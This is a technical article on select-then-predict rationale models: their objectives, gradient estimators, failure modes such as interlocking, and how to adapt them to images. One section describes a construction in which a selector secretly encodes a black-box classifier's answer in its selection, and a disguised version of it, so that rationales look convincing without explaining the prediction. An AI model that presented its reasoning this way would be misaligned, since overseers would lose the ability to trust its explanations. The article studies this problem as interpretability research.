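# Select-then-predict rationale extraction for images, tables and graphs

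## How select-then-predict works on text

A select-then-predict model consists of two neural networks. The selector reads the whole input and marks a small part of it, called the rationale. The predictor receives only the rationale and outputs a label, so the rationale shows which part of the input the label is based on.

Most popular tools for explaining neural networks take a trained network and estimate which parts of the input affected its output. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) repeat the common criticism that nothing ensures the network used the features these tools pick out. A select-then-predict model instead makes the explanation a step in the computation.

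*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design for text, with beer reviews as the main example. A reviewer describes a beer's look, smell and taste in a paragraph and gives each a star rating. A model that predicts five stars for look should be able to select "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and leave out the rest of the paragraph. Lei and colleagues called the selector a "generator" and the predictor an "encoder", and much later work still uses "generator" for the selector.

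The training data consisted of reviews and star ratings, with no labels showing which words to select. The selector learned which words to select only from how well the predictor did with the words it was given.

### The objective

Each word enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers. The selector runs over the text in both directions and gives every word a probability of selection, so the probability for "amber" depends on the words around it. The model then randomly draws a one or a zero for each word according to its probability, and the resulting list is the mask. The draws are independent in the simpler version of the 2016 model. In the "recurrent" version, each draw also depends on earlier choices, which makes it easier to select whole phrases. The predictor then reads the words marked one and outputs a rating between 0 and 1.

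Write x for the text, y for the true rating, z for the mask and f for the predictor. The cost of one mask on one review is

cost(z, x, y) = (f(z, x) − y)² + λ₁ · Σ zₜ + λ₂ · Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The squared term is the prediction loss, which is low only when the model can predict the rating accurately from the selected words alone. The next term adds λ₁ for each selected word. Without it, the selector could select the whole text, and the model would be an ordinary classifier. The last term adds λ₂ for each switch, a place where a selected word stands next to an unselected one. This discourages the selector from scattering its choices, which would make the rationale hard to read.

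The ten-word sentence "poured a lovely deep amber colour but smelled of cardboard" shows how the terms trade off. Suppose the reviewer gave the beer's appearance four and a half stars out of five, which is 0.9 on the model's scale. Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ₂ at twice λ₁, so this example uses 0.0003 and 0.0006. The predictions below are invented, and the other results are calculated.

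| Selected words | Count | Switches | Prediction | Squared error | Penalties | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely deep amber colour | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0028 |
| lovely, amber | 2 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.0009 | 0.0030 | 0.0039 |
| the whole sentence | 10 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.0001 | 0.0030 | 0.0031 |
| smelled of cardboard | 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.2500 | 0.0015 | 0.2515 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.0400 |

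The four-word phrase has a lower penalty than the two scattered words, even though it contains more words, because each scattered word stands alone. When λ₂ is twice λ₁, the penalty for an isolated word in the middle of a text is five times the penalty for a word that extends an existing run. Filling a gap of up to three words between two runs also gives a lower total penalty than leaving the gap open. The 2016 model therefore tends to return phrases.

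The whole sentence is a close second only because it is so short. The average review in the beer data has about 145 words, so selecting all of it at the same λ₁ would add a penalty of 0.0435, five times the mean squared error of the best network that Lei and colleagues trained on full reviews.

The selector spreads its probability over all possible masks, and training lowers the average loss under that spread rather than picking the best row from such a table. Ten words allow 1,024 masks, and 145 words allow more than 10⁴³. Lei and colleagues estimated the average from a few sampled masks per review because a yes-or-no choice has no gradient. Both networks learn at once. The selector shifts probability towards masks with lower loss while the predictor gets better at reading the masks it receives, so the values in the "prediction" column keep changing. Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and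 egg" problem because the selector needs a competent predictor to learn from, and the predictor needs sensible selections.

The count penalty also makes it hard to set a budget, the share of words that the selector may use. λ₁ controls how heavily each selected word is penalised, but how much text the selector will select at a given λ₁ only becomes clear after training. Later versions specify a length directly. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, apply no penalty until the rationale exceeds a chosen length. Dai and Goebel penalise the squared difference between the rationale's length and a target, for instance 10% of the words in a film review.

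### The beer reviews

The beer data suited a first test because 994 reviews came with each sentence labeled by the aspect of the beer it covers. Lei and colleagues used those labels only for scoring. They measured precision, the share of the words the model selected for an aspect that lay in sentences about that aspect.

Ratings for different aspects of one beer tend to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 63.5%, so a model predicting the appearance rating can do quite well from words about taste. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, chosen so that the ratings were less correlated. This step matters to anyone reusing the method because the objective rewards any words that predict the label, so whether the selected words describe the aspect being rated depends on the training data.

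For appearance, the recurrent version selected 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those were in the right sentences. The main baseline was an attention model, a network that gives every word a weight and uses the weights to average over the text. Of the 13% of words it weighted most heavily, 80.6% were in the right sentences. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) rebuilt the 2016 model and got similar figures (94.8% for appearance), then improved on them with a selector that is easier to train.

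| Precision of selected words (%) | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention model | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| 2016 model, independent choices | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| 2016 model, recurrent choices | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Bastings and colleagues | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

These numbers are good, but the measure is lenient. Any word in the right sentence counts as a hit, even "the", and missed evidence doesn't lower the score. Lei and colleagues ran a second test, without sentence labels, on finding similar questions on a technical help forum. Rationales containing about 12% of a question's words retrieved slightly better matches than the full question body (a mean average precision of 54.6 against 53.0), but question titles alone scored higher than both, at 60.0.

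The 2016 model worked less well on other text. Jain and colleagues rebuilt it on BERT, a pretrained language model, and ran it on five datasets. They had to search extensively for workable penalty weights, and results varied from one random seed to the next. The model also tended to select either everything or nothing. On news articles, its F1 score was 0.92, close to the 0.94 of a classifier given the full text. On abstracts of clinical trials, where it could use 10% of the text, its best score was 0.53, compared with 0.73 for the full-text classifier.

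### The exclusion guarantee

Unlike attention, select-then-predict guarantees that the content of unselected words cannot reach the predictor. Before the predictor runs, the mask multiplies each word's vector by one or zero, so an unselected word becomes a row of zeros. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this property "certification of exclusion"; a plainer name is "exclusion guarantee". It follows from the architecture, so it holds for a predictor of any size or complexity, whether or not the model has been trained.

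Attention does not remove words from the input as a select-then-predict mask does. A word with a low weight still contributes, and can contribute a lot. Jain and colleagues also point out that, inside a modern language network, the vector at one position may already carry information from every other word in the text, so weighting that vector is not the same as weighting that word. A select-then-predict model has the same problem if it applies the mask after the words have mixed, because zeroing a position then removes very little information. Dai and Goebel apply the mask to the raw word vectors, before any layer of the predictor combines them.

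*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) lists several practical uses of the guarantee. A developer can sort errors by whether the selector picked the wrong passage or the predictor drew the wrong conclusion from the right one. A person contesting a decision can point to a passage that the model left out.

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* guarantees that unselected input makes "no contribution to prediction", but this holds only while the mask stays fixed, because the selector takes the whole text as input. In the beer sentence, the predictor never received the word "cardboard", so changing it to "oranges" does not affect the predictor directly. However, the selector may then mark a different phrase, and the rating may change as a result. The predictor also receives the mask's pattern of ones and zeros,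 so the selector can signal the label through which words it picks, regardless of their meaning.

### The selector is itself unexplained

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a failure that needs no such signal, which they call a dominant selector. Take the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short". A selector might classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then pass "disappointed" to the predictor, which will also classify it as negative. The rationale looks reasonable and the predictor did use it, but it has nothing to do with why the selector classified the review as negative.

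*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model whose selector encodes the answer in the number of words it selects. The selector runs an ordinary black-box classifier trained on full reviews, then selects the first word if the answer is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The predictor learns to recover the answer from this selection. The model is as accurate as the black box, and the exclusion guarantee holds because the predictor sees only the selected words, but the rationales do not explain the answer.

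That version is easy to detect, so they disguised it. In the disguised version, the selector passes on the three most positive words when the hidden classifier predicts "positive" and the three most negative when it predicts "negative", which makes the rationales look excellent. One can then train a single network to imitate the whole process, and from the outside it looks like an ordinary selector. They conclude that accepting a rationale without knowing why the selector chose it is not very different from accepting a black-box prediction.

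Zheng and colleagues tested how predictable real selectors are by training two models on sentences from film reviews, one with the 2016 method and the other with Bastings and colleagues' method. They swapped single words for near-synonyms ("story" for "narrative") and kept the cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The selection still changed in 23% of these cases for the 2016 model and 34% for the newer one. In the newer model, about 70% of the changes fell on words other than the one replaced, often five or more positions away. Graduate students with machine-learning training then studied ten of a model's decisions and tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, about as many as they would have by guessing.

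The experiment is weaker evidence than the construction. Most of the changes involved a single word, the user study was small, and an unstable selector does not necessarily make the prediction covertly. But the construction alone refutes the claim that the architecture is interpretable by design. Jain and colleagues had already conceded that their own variant guarantees which text the classifier used but cannot explain why that text was selected.

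Researchers disagree on the remedy. Zheng and colleagues want selectors that people can understand. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer that a model predict first, then select supporting text and verify that the text leads to the same prediction. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, train one network both to classify the full text and to mark the words behind its answer, so the selection can't influence the prediction. This method also loses the exclusion guarantee, because the classifier reads every word.

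### Beyond text

Lei and colleagues ended by noting that one could extend the approach "to other applications or types of data". The two-network scheme allows this, but the 2016 model relies on three features of text.

- Its units carry meaning. A selected word tells a reader something. A single pixel tells almost nothing.
- Words come in a one-dimensional order, and the switch penalty needs one. An image has neighbours in two directions, a graph has neighbours but no sequence, and the order of columns in a table is usually arbitrary.
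- Blanks do little harm. People can read a review with most of its words missing, and so can a network trained on such fragments. In a table, by contrast, zero may be a perfectly ordinary value. Even on text the assumption is shaky: Jain and colleagues warn that zeroed word vectors may hamper the training of transformers, the family of networks to which BERT belongs.

By the time researchers working on rationales took up these problems in earnest, researchers in a separate literature had been building much the same model for tables and images. They call the task instance-wise feature selection, which means choosing the few features that matter for each example separately. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) presented a method called L2X and tested it on synthetic tables, film reviews and handwritten digits. Its reference list does not include Lei and colleagues. *INVASE*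 (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) presented a method that lets the number of selected features differ between examples.

The kinship is easiest to see in the common form that Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, wrote down for both methods. Training maximises the average of

log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ · R(s)

where s is the mask, m(x, s) is the input with unselected features hidden, q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label y, and R charges for the size of the selection. Flip the sign, replace the log-probability with a squared error, let R include the switches, and this is the 2016 objective. INVASE uses the bare count for R. L2X has no penalty and fixes a maximum number of features, k, in advance. Neither has a term for switches.

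| | 2016 text model | L2X | INVASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | generator | explainer | selector network |
| Predictor | encoder | variational family | predictor network |
| Rationale | rationale | selected features | selected features |
| Budget | price per word, λ₁ | fixed number, k | price per feature, λ |

INVASE also has a third, "baseline" network, which reads the full input during training. It stabilizes the selector's learning without changing the objective. This second literature now mostly uses the newer terms. *Hide&Seek* (2026), for example, describes the whole family of methods as a selector and a predictor.

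Lei and colleagues trained their pair of networks on star ratings, and the pair is itself the model that makes the prediction. Chen and colleagues instead designed L2X to explain an existing model, so they used that model's outputs as labels. The exclusion guarantee therefore covers only L2X's own predictor. The model being explained still receives the entire input, and its output may depend on features that L2X never selected.

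## Training a selector that makes yes-or-no choices

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Backpropagation calculates how much the loss would change if each adjustable number in the network changed slightly, and the optimiser then moves every number in the direction that lowers the loss. The predictor in a select-then-predict model can learn this way because it is an ordinary network for any given mask.

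Ordinary backpropagation can't train a selector through its yes-or-no choices. Suppose the selector gives an image patch a selection probability of 0.60 and the random draw selects the patch. At a probability of 0.61, the draw would almost certainly come out the same, so the mask, the prediction and the loss would not change, and the slope is zero. In the rare case where the draw does change, the loss jumps. Neither a zero slope nor a jump indicates whether the patch should be selected more often.

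### The score-function estimator

Lei and colleagues got round this by differentiating the probability of a mask instead of the mask itself. The quantity to minimise is the average cost over all masks, and the probability p(z) of a mask z varies smoothly with the selector's parameters θ. Since ∂p/∂θ equals p · ∂log p/∂θ,

∂/∂θ Σ p(z) · cost(z) = Σ p(z) · cost(z) · ∂log p(z)/∂θ

The right-hand side is an average over masks drawn from the selector, so it can be estimated from a few sampled masks. This estimate is called the score-function estimator, or REINFORCE. It is unbiased: its average over many draws is the true gradient. It uses the predictor's loss without differentiating the predictor, so it would also work with a predictor that has no gradient, such as a set of decision trees.

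The weakness of the score-function estimator is its variance, the scatter of single estimates around their average. Suppose a unit has a selection probability of 0.5, and the cost is 0.2 when the model selects it and 0.3 when it doesn't. The derivative of log p with respect to the selector's raw score is 1 − 0.5 if the unit is selected and 0 − 0.5 if not. The two possible estimates are therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15. Their average, −0.025, is correct and would make selection more likely. But each single estimate is at least four times too large in magnitude, and half of them have the wrong sign.

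Subtracting a baseline, a typical loss that doesn't depend on the draw, makes the estimates vary less without adding bias. With a baseline of 0.25, both estimates in the example become −0.025. INVASE's third network provides such a baseline.

A baseline helps less when there are many units. Every unit's update uses the same total loss, which also depends on the draws for all the other units, so each update is mostly noise from those other draws. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the variance grows linearly with the number of dimensions sampled. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generators, calls the variance prohibitive for outputs of hundreds or thousands of tokens.

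Jain and colleagues found that the 2016 model's F1 scores on single sentences from film reviews ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 across five seeds, which shows the effect on text.

### Gumbel-softmax and temperature

The main alternative replaces the yes-or-no draw with a smooth approximation. The selector gives each unit two raw scores, or logits: a₁ for selecting it and a₀ for leaving it out. Adding random noise from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each logit and taking the larger total gives a draw with exactly the right probabilities. Taking the larger total is still a hard choice, so Jang and colleagues used a softmax instead:

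s = exp((a₁ + g₁)/τ) / [exp((a₀ + g₀)/τ) + exp((a₁ + g₁)/τ)]

Here g₀ and g₁ are the noise terms, and s is a soft mask value between 0 and 1. The temperature τ sets how close s comes to a hard choice. Since the noise doesn't depend on the selector, backpropagation can compute gradients through the formula.

Consider a unit whose logit for selection is higher by 1, and set the noise to zero. The formula becomes 1/(1 + exp(−1/τ)).

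| Temperature τ | Soft value s | Change in s per unit of logit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |

At temperature 5 the unit is barely more selected than not, and at 0.1 it is selected outright. (The chance that a hard draw selects this unit is 0.73 at every temperature, because dividing both totals by τ doesn't change which is larger.)

The last column shows why nobody starts at a temperature of 0.1. With the noise included again, the slope at temperature 5 lies between 0.04 and 0.05 on 95% of draws, so the selector gets a small, steady signal. At 0.1, the variance problem returns, with about four draws in five giving a slope below 0.07, while a near tie can give 2.5. The drawback of a high temperature is that the gradients belong to a model with half-selected units, whereas the model that eventually runs makes yes-or-no choices.

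*REBAR* (Tucker, Mnih and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this bias with a coin that lands on 0 or 1. Training adjusts the coin's probability to minimise the average squared distance to 0.45. The best coin always lands on 0, which gives a squared distance of 0.2025, compared with 0.3025 for always landing on 1. A relaxed coin can also take values near 0.45, where the squared distance is almost zero, so training with the relaxation settled on a coin that sometimes lands on 0 and sometimes on 1. Lowering the temperature was enough to fix this example.

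Annealing starts training at a high temperature and lowers it as training proceeds. Dai and Goebel lower the temperature exponentially from 5 to 0.1, which puts it at about 0.7 halfway through. How much the schedule matters seems to depend on the task. Jang and colleagues found that various schedules worked, and they used a constant temperature of 1 in one experiment. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), however, reports that cooling too quickly severely hurt performance. Spreading the cooling over the whole run is therefore the safer default.

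Another drawback of plain Gumbel-softmax is that the exclusion guarantee fails during training. At temperature 5, the predictor receives roughly half of every unit, and halving a vector hides very little of its information. The straight-through version fixes this by using the hard mask in the forward pass, so the predictor receives only whole units and blanks. The backward pass uses the slope of the soft value.

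This makes the gradient estimate more biased, because the backward pass differentiates a different function from the one the forward pass computed. The added bias may be small. In simulations of interacting agents, *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) found that estimates at temperature 0.1 were, on average, close to the exact gradient.

Jang and colleagues compared the estimators on networks with 200 binary variables. The figures are losses, so lower is better.

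| Task | REINFORCE | Gumbel-softmax | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the lower half of a handwritten digit | 72.0 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| Generating whole digits | 112.2 | 105.0 | 111.5 |

On the second task, the straight-through version loses nearly all of its advantage over REINFORCE. Neither task involves selecting part of an input, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

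### A fixed number of units, and REBAR

The methods so far decide on each unit separately and use a penalty to limit how many they select. L2X instead sets the limit in the sampling step. Chen and colleagues apply Gumbel-softmax across all the features at once, which gives a nearly one-hot vector, with a single entry close to 1. They do this k times independently and take the largest value for each feature across the k vectors, so the result marks at most k features. They kept the temperature at 0.1 throughout.

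During training, L2X may mark fewer features than it draws, because independent draws can pick the same feature twice. If a selector has identified the right ten features and gives each a probability of 10%, ten draws mark only 6.5 different features on average. After training, L2X stops sampling and takes the ten highest-scoring features, so its predictor receives more features than it usually did in training.

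*Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (Xie and Ermon, 2019) replaced L2X's independent draws with a relaxed procedure that doesn't repeat features. In one example, a film review was shorter than the budget, but L2X still selected only part of it, and the confidence of the model being explained fell from 0.93 to 0.52. The new procedure selected the whole review. Its average gain over L2X was small, at up to 1%.

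REBAR combines the two approaches to the gradient. It applies REINFORCE to the hard mask and uses the loss under a soft mask as the baseline. Both masks come from the same noise, so their losses tend to rise and fall together, and subtracting the baseline removes much of the variance. Because this baseline depends on the draw, subtracting it would normally add bias, so Tucker and colleagues add back a correction calculated by backpropagating through the soft mask. The estimate is then unbiased at any temperature, so the temperature can be tuned during training for low variance instead of following a schedule. On images of digits and handwritten characters, REBAR had the lowest variance of the unbiased estimators they compared, but it took twice the computation per step.

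Newer estimators still face a trade-off between bias and variance. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) examines ReinMax, which is meant to reduce the bias of straight-through gradients. On a small image model, the standard deviation of ReinMax's gradients was 7.4, compared with 2.7 for the straight-through estimator.

### How the search grows

Each added unit doubles the number of possible masks. Fixing the budget helps less than one might hope.

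| Input | Units | Possible masks | Masks that select about 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 30 words | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 142,506 |
| Photograph cut into patches | 196 patches | 1.0 × 10⁵⁹ | 4 × 10³⁴ |
| Small image of a digit | 784 pixels | 1.0 × 10²³⁶ | 7 × 10¹⁴² |

Dai and Goebel trained on images divided into 196 patches for 35 epochs, or passes through the data. At one mask per pass, the model tries 35 masks for each image.

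Training can still work because the selector doesn't search each image from scratch; what it learns about wheels in one photograph carries over to the next. The gradient estimator also matters. REINFORCE has only the total loss for each mask and must divide the credit among 196 choices, whereas Gumbel-softmax provides a separate gradient for every patch from a single backward pass.

The easiest remedy is to use larger units. Grouping the 784 pixels into four-by-four blocks leaves 49 units and about 6 × 10¹⁴ possible masks.

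### Interlocking

Even a perfect gradient can lead to a poor selection, because it only measures how well the current predictor does. Yu and colleagues, in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, illustrate this with a text of two sentences, of which the selector may pick one. Sentence 1 is the better evidence. These are their example losses:

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
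|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Suppose an unlucky start leads the selector to pick sentence 2, and the predictor adapts to it. The loss is then 2. It rises to 10 if only the selector switches, and to 20 if only the predictor does. Both would have to switch together to bring the loss down to 1, and gradient descent can't coordinate that change. Yu and colleagues call this problem interlocking.

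Yu and colleagues trace it to the shape of the loss. For a fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in the probability of picking sentence 1. In the table, one predictor's line falls from 20 to 1 and the other's rises from 2 to 10. A predictor that keeps adapting follows whichever line is lower, so as the probability rises from 0 to 1, the loss climbs from 2 to 7.3 at two-thirds, then drops to 1. Following the lowest of several straight lines at each point always gives a concave, or hill-shaped, curve, and Yu and colleagues prove that the training objective is concave in general. Its low points are at the extremes, where the selector always makes the same choice.

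Concavity alone doesn't create a trap. The predictor must also do poorly on inputs it hasn't been shown. If it worked well with either sentence, its losses would be 1 and 2, and the selector could steadily reduce the loss from 2 to 1.

To test this, Yu and colleagues used the beer reviews again. The first sentence of a review usually describes appearance, and it contains the annotated evidence for smell or palate in at most 0.5% of the test reviews. They trained the predictor on first sentences alone for some epochs, then trained the selector and predictor together as usual.

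| Epochs on first sentences | Smell: picks first sentence | Smell: accuracy | Palate: picks first sentence | Palate: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 82.6% | 63.9% | 77.3% |
| 15 | 31.2% | 80.4% | 83.1% | 77.1% |
| 20 | 80.5% | 76.8% | 100.0% | 75.6% |

Accuracy on palate was 83.8% with normal training, so the worst case lost about eight points. But the F1 score of its rationales against human annotations fell from 51.0 to 0.6, which someone tracking only accuracy could easily miss.

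Yu and colleagues' remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that reads the whole text through attention weights, so the selector also gets a signal about sentences it isn't picking. After 20 epochs of bad pretraining, A2R reduced the share of first sentences among its selections to 41.5% for smell, but only to 97.0% for palate. A version trained only with attention, which in theory shouldn't interlock, also failed on palate. Yu and colleagues suspect that the predictor was so overtrained that its gradients had nearly vanished, so the palate result is weak evidence for interlocking in particular.

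They also set these traps deliberately, and the effects in ordinary training were milder. For the first six or seven epochs, the standard model, which should have been judging smell or palate, picked sentences about the beer overall in more than 20% of reviews. In ordinary training, A2R raised the rationale F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate. The gain may not carry over to larger networks. When Brinner and Zarrieß compared the methods on transformers, A2R's rationales matched human annotations slightly less well than the ordinary pair's on both datasets.

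Larger pretrained networks can make rationales worse. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced a small recurrent network with BERT in the standard model, and the rationale F1 for smell dropped from 41.8 to 32.0. They attribute this partly to BERT's word vectors, which become so similar in the last layers that the selector has difficulty distinguishing words, and partly to a predictor powerful enough to fit bad selections. Their own model selects from BERT's middle layers and also trains the predictor on the full text. Its F1 was 64.0, or 59.5 without the full-text training. Training the predictor on random masks also prepares it for selections that the selector isn't currently making.

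### Training the networks separately

Jain and colleagues avoid both the gradient problem and interlocking with a method called FRESH, which never trains the two networks together.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. Score each word's importance to that classifier, using its attention weights or gradients, and keep the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage.
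3. Train a new classifier on the kept text alone.

The new classifier is the predictor, and the exclusion guarantee covers it. The importance scores don't need to be faithful to the first classifier, because they only determine the new classifier's input. The builder sets the budget directly in step 2.

This table gives average F1 scores for rationales that consist of one continuous passage. FRESH used attention scores here.

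| Data | Share of text kept | Full text | Joint training (2016 method) | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| News articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Clinical-trial abstracts | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

FRESH's scores also varied less between training runs. On film-review sentences they ranged from 0.80 to 0.82 over five seeds, while those from joint training ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. FRESH's scores varied more on the trial abstracts, from 0.59 to 0.73. The comparison may somewhat disadvantage the joint model, because Jain and colleagues cut its rationales to the set length after training.

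FRESH gives up feedback, so step 3 cannot recover a useful passage that the importance scores miss. The first classifier also processes the full text and predicts an answer before the selection is made, as in the disguised black box of Zheng and colleagues. FRESH removes the joint training that rewards a hidden signal, but the selection can still reflect the first classifier's answer.

Feedback from the predictor may add little accuracy once good selections are available. On image patches, Dai and Goebel trained a small selector and predictor separately on the outputs of a larger model and got accuracies of 96.7% and 92.8% for two network sizes. Training the pair jointly as well gave 96.8% and 93.6%.

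Brinner and Zarrieß take the separation further with a single network that classifies from the full text. The network also outputs a mask for each class, with values between 0 and 1. To train the masks, the method blends each word towards a blank vector according to its mask value and feeds the result back into the network. It rewards masks that preserve the correct answer and penalises them if the network can still predict that answer from the words they leave out. These extra passes adjust only the masks. The classifier never trains on blended text, so it can't adapt to a bad selection. The method doesn't sample, so there is no estimator to choose.

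On 954 abstracts about invasive species, this network classified about as well as a standard one (an F1 of 0.777 against 0.776), while the ordinary selector and predictor reached 0.753. Its masks also agreed much better with human annotations, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.445 against 0.272. However, the method loses the exclusion guarantee and needs a second forward pass and more epochs. A classifier that has never trained on partly blanked text may also give odd outputs on it, and training could produce masks that exploit this. Brinner and Zarrieß expect the method to extend to images but tested it only on text.

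### Which method to use

Recent work mostly uses Gumbel-softmax. Dai and Goebel call it a "standard component" of the field and use the straight-through version for both text and image patches. Yuan and colleagues use Gumbel-softmax to prune words. No study compares all of these methods on images, tables and graphs, so the following advice is an extrapolation from the results above.

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Watch for |
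|---|---|---|
| About ten units, such as a narrow table | Calculate the average over all 1,024 masks exactly | Cost doubles with each added column |
| A few dozen units, or a predictor without gradients | REINFORCE with a baseline | Large differences between seeds |
| Hundreds of patches or nodes, with a flexible budget | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, cooled slowly from about 5 to 0.1 | Bias, and interlocking early in training |
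| A strict limit of k units | L2X's draws, or Xie and Ermon's version without repeats | Fewer than k units during training, with L2X |
| Results that change with the final temperature | REBAR | Twice the computation per step |
| A good full-input classifier already exists, or joint training keeps failing | FRESH | Evidence that the importance scores miss |
| The exclusion guarantee is unnecessary | Brinner and Zarrieß's single network | Untested beyond text |

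For most image and graph models, it makes sense to run FRESH first, even if the goal is joint training. FRESH is quick to set up and gives a score that the joint model should beat. If the joint model does worse at the same budget, the likely cause is the estimator or interlocking, since FRESH has already found a selection that works better. Both methods need to be run with several seeds.

The estimator can also distort comparisons between published methods, because a new model may outperform others just from having better gradients. To prevent this, Jethani and colleagues built a baseline with the same optimisation procedure as their own method, so any difference in results had to have another cause.

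## Building the model for images

An image has no words, so the builder must first decide which units the selector can choose from. The usual units are single pixels, square patches, and regions of similar colour found by a segmentation algorithm. The table compares them for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The number of regions is only an example, since it depends on the algorithm's settings.

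| Unit | Number of units | Possible masks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 50,176 | about 10¹⁵¹⁰⁴ | Scattered dots mean little to a reader |
| Patch of 16 by 16 pixels | 196 | about 10⁵⁹ | The grid cuts through objects |
| Segmented region | 50 | about 10¹⁵ | The outlines themselves carry information |

A selector that chooses individual pixels can stay within its budget without explaining the prediction. Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, point out that an evenly spaced mask can hide most of an image without hurting the classifier. The remaining pixels form a coarse copy of the whole picture, so a reader can't tell which part mattered. Dimming pixels instead of removing them has a similar flaw, because a network can still use an area that looks black to a person.

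Square patches leave fewer units to search through than single pixels do, and they suit networks that already process images in patches. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) used blocks of four by four pixels on face photographs, which reduced 16,384 pixels to 1,024 units. The grid is laid out regardless of what is in the picture, though, so one patch may contain half an eye and part of the wall behind it.

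Vandenhirtz and Vogt's model, P2P, selects whole regions instead. It divides the image using SLIC, a standard algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels into small, irregular patches called superpixels. Their number and shape differ from image to image, which is awkward for a network with a fixed output size. P2P's selector therefore outputs values for every pixel and averages them within each region. Gumbel-softmax then draws one choice per region. The budget counts pixels, because counting regions would favour large ones. In Vandenhirtz and Vogt's tests, the choice of segmentation algorithm made little difference.

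Unlike square patches, regions weaken the exclusion guarantee. The guarantee covers the values of unselected pixels, but the segmentation algorithm uses those values to draw the regions' outlines. If a region follows the edge of a bird, removing it leaves a bird-shaped hole. The predictor could recognise the bird from the hole, even if the selector had picked its regions at random.

### Contiguity in two dimensions

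The 2016 objective adds λ₂ for each switch between selected and unselected words. On a grid of patches, the counterpart of a switch is a boundary edge, where a selected patch touches an unselected one above, below or beside it:

λ₂ · ( Σ |z(i, j) − z(i, j+1)| + Σ |z(i, j) − z(i+1, j)| )

Here z(i, j) is the mask value of the patch in row i and column j. The first sum covers horizontal neighbours and the second covers vertical ones.

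A 15% budget on 196 patches allows about 30 patches. These are the counts for 30 units, none of them at the border:

| Arrangement of 30 units | Text: switches | Image: boundary edges |
|---|---|---|
| Together (one run, or a block of 5 by 6) | 2 | 22 |
| All isolated | 60 | 120 |

In text, the λ₂ penalty is 30 times as large for scattered selections as for grouped ones, but in an image it is only about 5.5 times as large, because even a compact block has a long outline. At the 2016 setting, where λ₂ is twice λ₁, a 30-patch block is penalized 30λ₁ for its patches and 44λ₁ for its outline, while a 30-word phrase is penalized 30λ₁ for its words and only 4λ₁ for its boundaries. A λ₂ copied from a text model would discourage selecting anything at all, so a lower starting value makes sense.

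The right value also depends on the patch size. Halving the side of each patch turns the 5-by-6 block into a 10-by-12 block. It then has four times as many patches but only twice as many boundary edges, so the outline counts half as much relative to the area.

This penalty favours compact shapes, which may not suit the task. A straight line of 12 patches has 26 boundary edges, while a 3 by 4 block has 14. A small λ₂ would work better for thin targets such as a ship's mast or a hairline fracture.

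Two implementation details can distort the penalty. A 5-by-6 block in the corner of the image has only 11 boundary edges, because two of its sides have no neighbours, so the penalty favours corners. Surrounding the mask with a border of zeros restores the count to 22. Listing the patches row by row and reusing the one-dimensional penalty from text also distorts it. On a grid 14 patches wide, the 5-by-6 block then has 10 switches, whereas two full rows plus two patches have at most 2, so the selector learns to select horizontal bands.

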